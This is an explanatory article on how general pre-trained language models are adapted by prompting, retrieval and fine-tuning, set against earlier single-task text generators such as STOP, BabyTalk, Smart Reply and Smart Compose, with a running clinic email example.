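# General-purpose language models and single-task systems: how fine-tuning adapts one model to email, health and other fields

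## What do "task-agnostic", "pre-trained" and "fine-tuned" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, without a particular task in mind, which makes it task-agnostic. People then use it for jobs such as drafting emails, summarising reports, translating and answering questions about health. Older text-writing programs were single-task systems. Developers built each one for a single purpose, such as suggesting short replies to emails or composing letters to smokers, and it could do nothing else.

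Large language models have replaced most single-task systems, but companies and hospitals usually adapt a general model after its first training. They do this by giving it instructions, giving it documents, or training it further, which is called fine-tuning. An example shows how these methods differ. Suppose a patient writes to her clinic: "I forgot my tablet this morning. Should I take two tomorrow?" The clinic wants a language model to draft the reply.

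### Tokens, parameters and prompts

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each. Other languages break into smaller pieces, and in one German example from the textbook, twelve words make 27 tokens. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. The vocabulary of A.X K2, a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, has 163,840 tokens (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

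Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write something such as an email, the program picks one token (the likeliest, or one at random in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. In the illustration, adding "all" raises the probability of "the" to 0.77.

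The model calculates the probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers that training sets. Models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions; A.X K2 has 688 billion. None of these numbers is labelled as the entry for missed tablets, so a pharmacist could not look up that entry and correct it.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. In the clinic's case, it contains the patient's email. It usually also contains a system prompt, which the patient doesn't see and which the clinic's software adds at the start to set the model's role and tone. The model receives all of this as one string of tokens.

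### The training loss

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. That measure is the loss. At each position in a training text, the procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss for the text is the sum:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability given to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Say the training text is a medicine leaflet with the sentence "Do not take a double dose", and the model, partway through training, gives these (invented) probabilities:

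| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take | a | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Do not take a | double | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Do not take a double | dose | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The total is 2.53 (the rounded figures add up to 2.52). Nearly two thirds of it comes from "double", the token the model gave the lowest probability. A correct token with probability 1 would add nothing, and one with probability 0.01 would add 4.61, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.08, the probability of the whole continuation "a double dose", and the negative logarithm of 0.08 is also 2.53. Lowering the loss therefore means making the real text more probable. Jurafsky and Martin divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives 0.84 here, so that long and short texts can be compared.

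The procedure then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts them all slightly in that direction. It continues from the correct text, even if the model predicted something else, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Training on so much text is practical because no one has to label it. The next word in the document is already the right answer.

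The formula has no term for email, medicine or truth. If the training text includes a forum post that wrongly recommends two tablets, predicting that post more accurately lowers the loss, just as predicting the leaflet more accurately does.

### The same procedure on different text

Pre-training is the first, general run of this procedure, on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or goals. In its simplest form, the loss stays the same and only the text changes. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), fine-tuning on example answers is "no different from pre-training" apart from the smaller and better dataset.

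SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on about 60.6 billion, about 135 times fewer. The peak learning rate, which controls how large each update to the parameters is, was also about fifteen times lower in the main fine-tuning stage than in pre-training.

When the examples come in pairs, such as a question with its answer, fine-tuning usually counts the loss only on the answer. If the clinic fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence, each patient's email serves as context and only the nurse's reply counts toward the loss, so the model is trained to write replies, not patients' emails.

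A pre-trained model can already continue any text, but a likely continuation is often not a useful answer. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a plausible continuation because a document could contain a list of similar requests. In the same way, a model that has only been pre-trained might follow the patient's email with an email from another patient. Developers deal with this through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses.

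People in the field use "fine-tuning" loosely. Jurafsky and Martin include continued pre-training, which is further next-token training on a field's raw text, such as medical papers, without questions and answers. Developers also use the term for training with rewards, which raises the probability of responses that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as the answer to a sum. Training with rewards uses a different loss, so fine-tuning is strictly the same procedure as pre-training only when the model trains on example text.

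A fine-tuned model's base model is the model it was tuned from, although textbooks often reserve the term for a model that has only been pre-trained. A clinic's supplier will probably start from an instruction-tuned model. The fair comparison is then with that model, because almost any fine-tuning would look good against one that has only been pre-trained.

### Instructions, documents and changed parameters

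Each probability depends on two things, the text so far and the parameters. Instructions and retrieved documents change the text. Fine-tuning changes the parameters.

Instructions are the easiest way to adapt the model. The clinic can write in the system prompt that the model drafts replies for a nurse to check, that it should use short sentences, and that it should tell patients with worrying symptoms to telephone. The clinic can also include a few old emails with their replies as examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call this few-shot prompting (zero-shot if there are no examples) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They usually put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning at that time typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

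The examples in a prompt seem to supply mostly the task and the format. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with incorrect answers can still improve a system's results. So the clinic's old replies would show the model how long a reply should be and how to sign it off, but they are a poor way to teach it pharmacology. The prompt's effect ends with the conversation, so the software has to send the same instructions again for the next patient.

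The right answer depends on which medicine the patient takes, but her email does not name it, so the prompt still lacks that fact. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents, here the patient's medication list and then the leaflet for that medicine, and adds their text to the prompt. The model's parameters do not change. Jurafsky and Martin give several reasons for using retrieval. Facts that a model reproduces from its parameters can be wrong or out of date, and private material such as medical records should never have been in the training text. The software can also show the nurse the passage the draft is based on, so she can check the draft.

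Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right document. One classic method scores each document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. To calculate a word's weight, it divides the total number of documents by the number that contain the word, then takes the base-10 logarithm of the result. In a collection of 1,000 leaflets, "tablet" might occur in every one and would then have a weight of 0, while a drug name that occurs in only one leaflet would have a weight of 3. A search on the patient's own words would therefore have few distinctive words to match, so the medication list has to come first. If the search returns the leaflet for a different drug, the model may well draft a clear and polite reply based on that leaflet.

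With fine-tuning, the clinic would train the model further on several thousand of its past emails and the nurses' replies. (Some methods adjust every parameter; others, such as LoRA, train only a small added set.) This has a lasting effect on what the model writes by default. Without any instruction in the prompt, its drafts would tend to match the nurses' tone and length, and to ask which medicine the patient means before answering. But fine-tuning on old emails does not give the model this patient's record. And if a manufacturer changes its advice on missed doses, the old advice stays in the parameters until someone trains the model again, whereas with retrieval the clinic only has to replace the leaflet.

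The clinic could combine these methods by fine-tuning the model for manner, retrieving the leaflet for the facts, and putting rules that change from week to week in the system prompt.

### What "task-agnostic" does and does not claim

In the narrow sense, "task-agnostic" describes the training goal. *Should We Be Pre-training?* (2021) calls pre-training "end-task agnostic" because it takes place entirely before any training on the end task and does not include that task's objective. Brown and colleagues describe earlier pre-trained models as task-agnostic in architecture, meaning that one network design served every task, although each task still needed its own fine-tuning. They wanted GPT-3 to have task-agnostic performance, with one set of parameters doing many tasks from the prompt alone.

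None of this makes a model equally good at everything. Because it is trained to predict the next token, a model tends to do better when the correct answer is probable text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable string of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, even though only the cipher's rule should matter. Those figures are for a 2023 model and shouldn't be taken as a measure of current ones, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same mechanism for language models in general. For the clinic, this suggests paying extra attention to a medicine whose missed-dose rule differs from the usual one, since the usual wording is more probable.

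The choice of data matters at least as much. SK Telecom was building a model for agents (software that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps) and chose its pre-training data accordingly. Web text falls from 69.91% of the planned mixture in the first stage to 10.49% in the last. Data for agent work have no separate entry in the first stage and reach 25.55% by the last. Text in the form of instructions and responses rises from 3.45% to 22.49% in the second stage, before any fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar approach for an open model. After the main pre-training, the model was trained on a further 100 billion selected tokens, including synthetic mathematics and instruction data. The developers judged candidate mixtures partly by fine-tuning models trained on them and testing the results. The loss is still not specific to any task, but the developers chose the text with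 several tasks in mind, so it's hard to say that the models were pre-trained without any task in view.

Languages get unequal shares too. English makes up 72.72% of A.X K2's first-stage mixture, Korean 15.40% and Japanese 1.41%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test with the same questions in each language, SK Telecom's previous model scored 89.5% in English and 68.0% in Japanese, while A.X K2 scored 89.75% and 85.75%. The company had broadened the multilingual text between the two models, but it changed so much else that we can't credit the data with the whole improvement. Jurafsky and Martin say that authors in the United States and other rich countries wrote a disproportionate share of the usual training text, which skews models' output towards those authors' topics and perspectives.

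Task-agnostic models are better known as "foundation models", a term from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). They define a foundation model as one trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, and the definition covers images and other data as well as language. They rejected "task-agnostic model" because it describes how the model is trained but leaves out what follows for the applications built on it. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that the model is unfinished and needs adapting. That second objection has lost some of its force, since the models that companies now offer to the public have already been through instruction tuning and much else. Their warning that every adapted model inherits the flaws of the foundation model it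 is built on has held up better. If a popular model tends to give bad advice about missed tablets, a thousand clinics that build on it all start with the same bad advice, and each has to notice and correct it for itself.

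## How did single-task text generators work, and what made them dependable?

In older single-task systems, people wrote rules for every decision, including which facts to mention and how to word them. Later ones, such as Google's Smart Reply for email, used neural networks trained on examples, but could only offer replies from an approved list. Both designs were dependable mainly because they restricted what the program could write. Single-task systems also had no shared foundation model to inherit flaws from.

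### The pipeline

The field that studies such programs is called natural language generation. Reiter and Dale (1997), in *Building applied natural language generation systems*, divided the work into six tasks: choosing the content, putting it in order, grouping the facts into sentences, choosing the words, deciding how to refer to each person or thing ("Mrs Stewart", "she"), and producing grammatical sentences. Rule-based systems usually do this in a pipeline, a chain of modules in which each passes its result to the next. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the pipeline as the field's "consensus" architecture.

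When the input is raw sensor data, the program must first find patterns in the readings and interpret them. In *Natural Language Generation*, Reiter (2024) gives the small example of a program that writes feedback for drivers. Its input is a car's speed at each second and the name of the street. The example has two streets, both with a 30 mph limit.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal analysis (find patterns) | Speeding on King Street from 9:00:01 to 9:00:05 and from 9:00:09 to 9:00:10; speeding on St Machar Drive from 9:00:18 to 9:00:19 |
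| Data interpretation (work out what they mean) | A cluster of two incidents on King Street, and a single incident on St Machar Drive |
| Document planning (choose and order the content) | Report the King Street cluster and leave out the other incident |
| Microplanning (choose the words) | Subject "you", verb "speed" in the past tense, "twice", "on King Street" |
| Surface realisation (produce the sentence) | "You sped twice on King Street." |

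If a driver objects to the word "twice", a developer can trace it back to the readings and find that it depends on one rule. At 9:00:03 the speed dropped to exactly 30 for a single reading, and the program treats that dip as noise because GPS measurements are inexact. Without this rule, the program would count three incidents on King Street. The driver may still think the report is unfair, but they can dispute a specific rule, and a developer who changes it can predict the effect on later reports.

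Rules also make a program easy to test, because the same input always gives the same text. *A Hybrid Natural Language Generation System Integrating Rules and Deep Learning Algorithms* (2020) makes this point and names stiff style as the main drawback.

### STOP: letters to smokers

In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Aberdeen built STOP, a system that wrote letters encouraging people to give up smoking. Each smoker filled in a four-page paper questionnaire, staff scanned it, and the program produced a letter of four small pages. Experts on smoking and on patient information worked with the programmers to devise the system's phrases and rules.

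The rules first put each smoker in one of seven categories, according to how soon they intended to stop and how they weighed the pros and cons of smoking. The category determined the letter's main topics. People who intended to stop within a month got mostly practical advice, while people who were tempted but not very motivated got mostly reasons to stop. The rules then used each smoker's individual answers to select the paragraphs. For example, one woman ticked that smoking helped her with stress and that she feared putting on weight, so her letter had a paragraph on each.

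Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001), in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, tested STOP in a randomised controlled trial with 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen. After everyone had filled in the questionnaire, the researchers sent each person, at random, a tailored letter, a standard letter or just a note of thanks. The standard letter was essentially STOP's output for a blank questionnaire, so both letters drew on the same expert text and the trial isolated the effect of tailoring. Six months later the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with saliva tests. They treated people as still smoking unless they could confirm that they had stopped.

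| Group | Smokers | Confirmed as having stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 857 | 30 | 3.5% |
| Standard letter | 846 | 37 | 4.4% |
| No letter | 850 | 22 | 2.6% |

The tailored letters did slightly worse than the standard one, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The standard letter's advantage over no letter was borderline after adjustment for differences between the groups (P = 0.07). But the standard letter was very cheap, at an estimated £37 to £89 for each extra person who stopped.

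Some results hinted that tailoring helped. Among people who answered the follow-up questionnaire, 64% of those who got the tailored letter remembered it, compared with 46% of those who got the standard one. More people had also kept the tailored letter. Memory is poor evidence here, though, since about a fifth of those who got no letter "remembered" one too. Among heavy smokers who did not quit, those who got the tailored letter were more likely to have moved closer to trying than those who got no letter. That finding comes from a subgroup analysis done after the main one, and Lennox and colleagues say it needs confirming.

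In *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, who developed STOP, discuss why it failed. Any letter from the doctor's surgery may have the same effect, whatever it says. A multiple-choice form may also reveal too little about a person's life. In a small pilot study, a single mother explained that an earlier attempt to quit had failed because of the stress of a child's tantrum, which no box on the form covered. The trial may also have been too small to detect an effect in particular groups, or the rules may have been wrong.

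The rules' reliance on a well-known theory, the stages of change model, may explain that last possibility. The theory holds that people who are not ready to quit need motivation more than technique. As a result, only about a third of the tailored letters included practical advice on how to stop, while every standard letter did. The lack of such advice was also the most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters. If this explanation is right, STOP did what its designers intended, but their intentions were mistaken. Being able to trace a text to its rules did not make the text effective, but it let the developers identify the rule they would change.

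A 20-month trial costing about £75,000 showed that STOP didn't work. Asking readers whether they liked their letters would have been much cheaper but would have missed the problem, because the two groups rated their letters about equally useful and relevant.

### BabyTalk: summaries from intensive care

BabyTalk was a family of three systems that wrote about babies in a neonatal intensive care unit from the hospital's electronic patient records. BT45 summarised recent events for doctors and nurses deciding on treatment. BT-Nurse wrote a report for the nurse starting a 12-hour shift, and BT-Family wrote a daily report for the parents. Reiter, who worked on them, calls BabyTalk one of the most sophisticated rule-based generators ever built.

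Much of the difficulty came from unreliable data. When a baby kicked or a nurse picked it up, a sensor could lose contact with the skin and the recorded heart rate could fall to zero. A program that accepted every reading as correct would have reported that the baby's heart had stopped. BabyTalk therefore used a statistical noise detector, which its developers had tuned on clinical data with the false readings marked by hand. It also used rules to catch errors in the record itself, such as wrong times.

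The program also had to connect events. One BT45 summary describes staff ventilating a baby by hand several times, "causing 2 successive bradycardias", which are spells of slow heartbeat. Sensors don't record causes, so this link came from the data-interpretation stage. A bad rule there could produce a false statement about a sick baby from accurate readings, but a doctor who doubted the statement could at least ask which rule and readings were behind it.

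BT-Family used plainer language, such as "He was stable during the day and night." The three systems had a similar architecture, but each reader needed different content, so the developers wrote different rules for choosing it, and different wording rules for the parents. Having to write these rules is the main drawback of the approach. According to Reiter, a large system may need thousands of rules, and projects often spend more time on interpreting the data than on anything else. Even simple descriptions require care. In the driving example, a system using a standard statistical trend line would describe a car as speeding up from 17 to 33 mph, although the first and last readings were 15 and 32. The trend line fits the data better overall, but most readers find the resulting description confusing.

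Building such a system is worth the effort when one task comes up very often. The company Arria built a rule-based system meant to write weather forecasts for 5,000 places, far more than human forecasters could manage. But none of Arria's weather rules, and hardly any of STOP's, would help the clinic whose patient forgot her tablet. A developer would have to start again, with a pharmacist's rules for each medicine. The patient would probably also have to fill in a form, because rule-based systems usually work from structured data, rarely from free text like her email. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, write that early language systems with hand-written rules were generally "limited to the situations imagined by the designer", and that the best solution was often to keep their subject narrow.

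Reiter says in *Questions from readers of my book* (2026) that rules are still used mainly where a text must be correct, often in hybrids where rules select the content and a large language model puts it into words. He would probably build BabyTalk that way today, with rules for the core content and a language model to adapt it to each reader and add background. Writing the rules may also take people less work in future. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), language models write the code for a rule-based generator.

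### Smart Reply: choosing from an approved list

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a very different single-task system, which suggested up to three short replies to an email that the user could send with a tap. Google built it for Inbox, an email app it offered at the time, after finding that about a quarter of replies had 20 tokens or fewer. When the paper appeared, people used Smart Reply for about 10% of the replies they sent from Inbox on mobile devices.

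Nobody wrote rules for which reply suits which email. Google trained the system on 238 million messages, 153 million of which had no reply.

A small neural network called the triggering model first estimates how likely the user is to answer each incoming email from a phone. It uses the words of the message and other signals, such as whether the sender is in the user's address book. If the estimate is too low, the user sees no suggestions. This step is meant to filter out newsletters, as well as open-ended questions and sensitive topics, for which a short reply would be wrong. About 11% of messages get through, which also saves a lot of computation.

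A larger network then scores possible replies. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, meaning that it processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what came before. The score of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the email and the tokens before it:

P(reply | email) = P(r₁ | email) × P(r₂ | email, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | email, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

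where r₁ to rₘ are the tokens of the reply. The training minimised the same loss that large language models use, counted on the reply only. The LSTM was therefore a language model in its own right and could have written replies freely. Google did not allow that, because a likely reply is not always a good one. Kannan and colleagues give "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone" as examples of what such a model might suggest.

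Instead they prepared a set of approved responses. They started with the few million most frequent sentences in the data, with the senders' identities removed. To group these by meaning, they defined about 100 clusters, such as "thanks", and gave each one three to five examples. An algorithm extended these labels to similar sentences and proposed new clusters for sentences that fitted none. Human raters then checked that the top sentences in each cluster belonged there.

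Scoring every approved reply for every email would be too slow, so the program stores the replies as a tree of permitted beginnings and searches that. Suppose the approved replies were only "Yes, I can", "Yes, I will" and "Sorry, I can't". After "Yes, I", the search could continue with "can" or "will". It would drop "Yes, I might", even if the network rated it highly probable, because no approved reply begins that way. At each step the search keeps only a fixed number of the best beginnings, called the beam. The amount of computation depends on the size of the beam and the length of the replies, and barely on how many replies Google has approved.

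The search found the same best reply as scoring the entire set 93% of the time with a beam of 16 and 99% of the time with a beam of 128. These figures measure how often the search matched the network's own top choice, not how often that choice was a good reply. A closer test of quality used emails whose real reply was in the approved set. The network ranked that reply in its top ten 48% of the time, compared with 32% when replies were ranked by how common they were.

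The last step makes the suggestions differ. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the network's ten highest-scoring replies were versions of yes, and the other was "What time?" The program first lowers the scores of very general replies. It then goes down the list and skips any reply from a cluster it has already used. If the top suggestions include a yes but no negative reply, it searches again among only the negative replies and puts the best one third. For the meeting question, the program suggested "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Two of these still mean yes, presumably because they came from different clusters. When Google switched this step off, clicks on suggestions fell by about 7.5%.

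### What approval can and cannot guarantee

Smart Reply showed users only sentences from an approved list, so it could not make up a drug dose or insult someone in a way that nobody had foreseen. But the raters who judged whether a sentence belonged with others of the same meaning could not judge it against every email it might answer.

A patient might email a nurse to ask whether to take two tablets tomorrow. The triggering model should keep Smart Reply from suggesting answers to an email like hers. If it failed, the nurse would see both a yes and a no, because of the rule that adds a negative reply. Both would be approved sentences, and one of them could harm the patient. The nurse needs to ask which medicine the patient means, but Smart Reply would suggest that question only if enough Gmail users had written it for it to join the approved set. Smart Reply was safe largely because it dealt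 with meetings and thank-yous and a person chose what to send. Developers can still use approved responses to limit what a medical chatbot tells patients, but here again the set may not include a reply that fits the question.

When Google redesigned Smart Reply in 2017, it kept the approved set of replies and replaced the slow part, the LSTM. In the new version, described by Henderson and colleagues, one network turns the email into a list of numbers and another turns each reply into a list of the same length. Each reply's score is the dot product of the two lists, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Because the replies are fixed, Google could calculate their lists in advance.

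When Google first tested the redesign with users, it got only 67% of the old system's click rate because it favoured long and very specific replies. For example, it ranked "It's printed." above "Yes, I did." as a reply to "Did you manage to print the document?" A bonus for common replies raised the rate to 88%. Better sampling of the training data and a network that could use other parts of the email, such as the subject line, raised it to 104%. The final system kept that rate and took 1% of the old system's time. The developers of the 2016 system had needed to penalise common replies instead, so the right balance evidently depends on the model and has to be found by testing on users.

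### Smart Compose: completing sentences

Smart Reply did not help people write longer emails. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system that suggests how to finish a sentence while the user is typing it. The model builds each suggestion word by word from a vocabulary of 50,000 English words, rather than choosing from an approved list. It uses the text so far, the subject, the previous email, the date and the user's locale. If the previous email was "Thank you!" and the user types "Y", it suggests "You're welcome".

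Gmail shows only the top suggestion, and only if the model gives it a high enough probability. In tests of one version, one-word suggestions matched what the user wrote 85% of the time, while five-word suggestions matched 32% of the time. The program runs at almost every keystroke and had to respond within 60 milliseconds in 90% of cases. Google therefore stayed with an LSTM, although Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, predicted the text better.

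Smart Compose could also adapt to its user. For each person, Google trained a small model on their recent sent mail and mixed its predictions with those of the shared model:

P(next word) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(shared)

The mixture performed best in tests when α was 0.4. After "Will this work for sm", the shared model alone suggested "small group?", while the mixture suggested "smartcompose?" for a test account whose owner evidently wrote about that project. In use, personalisation raised the click rate by around 6%.

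Without a list of approved replies, the developers could no longer vet each suggestion before anyone saw it. They found that after "I am meeting an investor next week" the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", and after the same sentence about a nurse, "Did you want to meet her". They had no list from which to delete these suggestions, so they blocked every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun, even when the email had already made clear who "she" was. Such a filter only deals with faults that someone has already noticed, and Gmail's current tools, which draft whole emails, leave far more room for unnoticed ones.

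## Why did one pre-trained model replace many single-task systems?

One pre-trained model replaced many single-task systems mainly because it reduced the work needed for each new task. Smart Reply and Smart Compose each needed its own network and a large collection of emails to train it. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI and Google found ways to reuse one pre-trained model for many tasks, and each new method reduced the work further.

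| Year | Model | What a developer still supplied for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Purpose-built networks | A network design and a large set of labelled examples |
| 2018 | GPT, BERT | Labelled examples and a small output layer |
| 2019 | T5 | Labelled examples and a short text prefix |
| 2019–2020 | GPT-2, GPT-3 | A prompt, usually with a few examples |
| 2021 | FLAN | An instruction |

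### GPT and BERT: a fine-tuned copy for each task

Before 2018, a team building a program to answer questions about a passage usually designed a network for that job. The team could reuse word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, but most of the network's parameters started out random.

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described OpenAI's first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a Transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task. To use the same network every time, they wrote each task's input as a single string. If the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the string held the first sentence, a separator and the second sentence. A small added layer turned the network's output into an answer. GPT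 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets.

When the researchers trained the same network on the tasks without pre-training it, its average score on eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn both English and the task from the same labelled examples. After pre-training, phrases with similar uses already produce similar numbers inside the network, so fine-tuning mostly has to connect those numbers to the labels. On a test of rating how alike two sentences are, with about 5,700 training examples, pre-training raised the score from 30.9 to 82.0. On a test with 392,000 examples, it raised the score only from 75.7 to 81.8. Smaller datasets did not always gain more, though. On the smallest, with about 2,500 examples, accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 56.0%.

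In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name, which reached 70.1% on that smallest dataset and set new records on eleven tasks. During pre-training, the model learned to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. In "I forgot my ____ this morning", the words after the gap help to fill it, but GPT could use only the words before it. Using both sides suited BERT to judging existing text, but not to writing, where the words to the right don't exist yet.

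If the clinic wanted BERT to sort emails into "urgent", "prescription" and "appointment", it would need to add a new output layer. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters and summarises an email as 1,024 numbers. The new layer needs one weight for each combination of number and label, so it adds only 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts the other 340 million too, but they start from useful values. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT for any of their tasks in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's training hardware, though each task still produced a separate copy of the model.

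### Three hundred labelled emails

*An Evaluation of Transfer Learning for Classifying Sales Engagement Emails* (2019) shows how many labelled examples a business might need. Liu, Dmitriev and colleagues, who worked at the sales software company Outreach, had 3,840 replies from potential customers, each labelled as positive, an objection, a request to unsubscribe, or unclear. Staff had to do the labelling because business emails are too sensitive to send to outside contractors.

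The study compared fine-tuned BERT with classifiers that left a pre-trained model or word vectors unchanged and trained only a small network on top. Fine-tuned BERT did better than these alternatives once it had about 300 labelled messages to train on, and worse with fewer. With 500 it scored 0.82, while the best alternatives needed about 2,000 to reach 0.80. With all the training data it scored 0.874, against 0.831 for the best alternative, which used simple word vectors.

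Each message has one label, so these scores are the share of messages classified correctly. The final gap is about 16 of the 384 test messages. Labelling every message an objection would have scored 0.56. All the alternatives also used pre-trained components, so the study compares ways of reusing pre-training. It didn't test how a network with no pre-training would have done with 300 messages.

### T5: every task as text in, text out

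Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, removed the separate output layers. Their model, Google's T5, takes text and writes text for every task, and a prefix specifies the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should write "Das ist gut." To classify a pair of sentences, it writes the label as a word, such as "entailment", and it writes similarity scores as text too, such as "2.6". The same network, loss and way of producing output covered translation, summarising, classification and question answering, though the researchers usually still fine-tuned a copy for each task.

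They too trained the network with and without pre-training. Two of the scores below, ROUGE and BLEU, measure the overlap in words and phrases between a text and one that a person wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | With pre-training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (% exactly right) | 80.88 | 50.31 |
| Summarising news (ROUGE-2) | 19.24 | 17.60 |
| Translating English to Romanian (BLEU) | 27.65 | 24.04 |
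| Translating English to French (BLEU) | 39.82 | 39.77 |

English-to-French translation gained almost nothing from pre-training because it already had a very large set of translated sentences. Pre-training makes up for a shortage of training examples, so it helps little when there are already plenty. The pre-training text was also all in English.

Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, fine-tuned T5 to turn facts into sentences and compared it with DualEnc, a system built for that purpose and then the best on this test. DualEnc used one network to put the facts in order and another to write the text. The two had similar BLEU scores on subjects that appeared in the training examples, 63.9 for T5 and 63.4 for DualEnc. On new subjects, T5 scored 52.8 and DualEnc 36.7. Human raters judged 90% of T5's texts on new subjects accurate, compared with 66% of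 DualEnc's.

When given the fact that the singer Andra's genre is rhythm and blues, DualEnc wrote "Andra singer is rhythm and blues" and T5 wrote "Andra is a singer who plays rhythm and blues". The 18,100 training examples could not cover every kind of fact, but T5's pre-training text probably included many sentences about singers and what they play. Model size also mattered, since the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, scored only 38.8 on new subjects. The rival systems were all neural networks, so the experiment provides little evidence about hand-written rules like BabyTalk's.

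Pre-training that resembles the final task does not always work better than more general pre-training. PEGASUS, a summarising model, was pre-trained to write the most important sentences of a document after they had been removed, using the rest of the text. It had outscored a much larger T5 on news summaries, but *A Thorough Evaluation of Task-Specific Pretraining for Summarization* (Rothe, Maynez and Narayan, 2021) found that the largest T5 overtook PEGASUS after a change to a setting that affects the length of the output.

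A controlled comparison of T5's and PEGASUS's pre-training methods used the same network size, pre-training text and number of training steps for both. After fine-tuning on all the examples, T5's more general method was level or slightly ahead on three summarising datasets (on one-sentence BBC summaries, it scored 36.65 against 36.58). With fewer examples, the results were mixed. On the BBC summaries, T5's method scored higher with 10 examples and PEGASUS's with 1,000. On another news dataset, PEGASUS's method scored higher at every size below the full dataset, but with 1,000 examples or fewer, both methods did worse than copying the article's first three sentences.

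In grammar correction, however, a model pre-trained to repair deliberately garbled sentences scored 59.67 after full fine-tuning, while T5's method scored 55.07. A model pre-trained to write missing sentences scored only 39.63. Tailored pre-training can therefore still help, but a developer has to pay for a new pre-training run, and the resulting model may be worse at everything else. Rothe and colleagues recommended the general method largely because of that cost.

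### Why predicting the next token teaches other tasks

BERT and T5 still needed labelled examples for each task. In 2019, OpenAI tested GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next token. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on about 8 million web pages linked on the forum Reddit. They reasoned in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that ordinary text already contains demonstrations of many tasks.

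One web page quotes someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and says, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A model that can translate is better at predicting what follows "in French:". People also end long forum posts with "TL;DR:" ("too long, didn't read") and a short summary, and FAQ pages give an answer after each question. Being able to translate, summarize or answer questions therefore lowers the model's loss on text like this.

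The arithmetic of the loss makes this more precise. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the loss for a passage that contains a task and its answer splits into two parts:

loss(passage) = loss(task and input) + loss(answer, given task and input)

Fine-tuning on labelled pairs reduces a model's loss on the answer, which is one part of its loss on the whole passage. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole passage would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the answer. No real training run gets that far, and in early experiments, learning from whole passages was much slower than learning from labelled examples.

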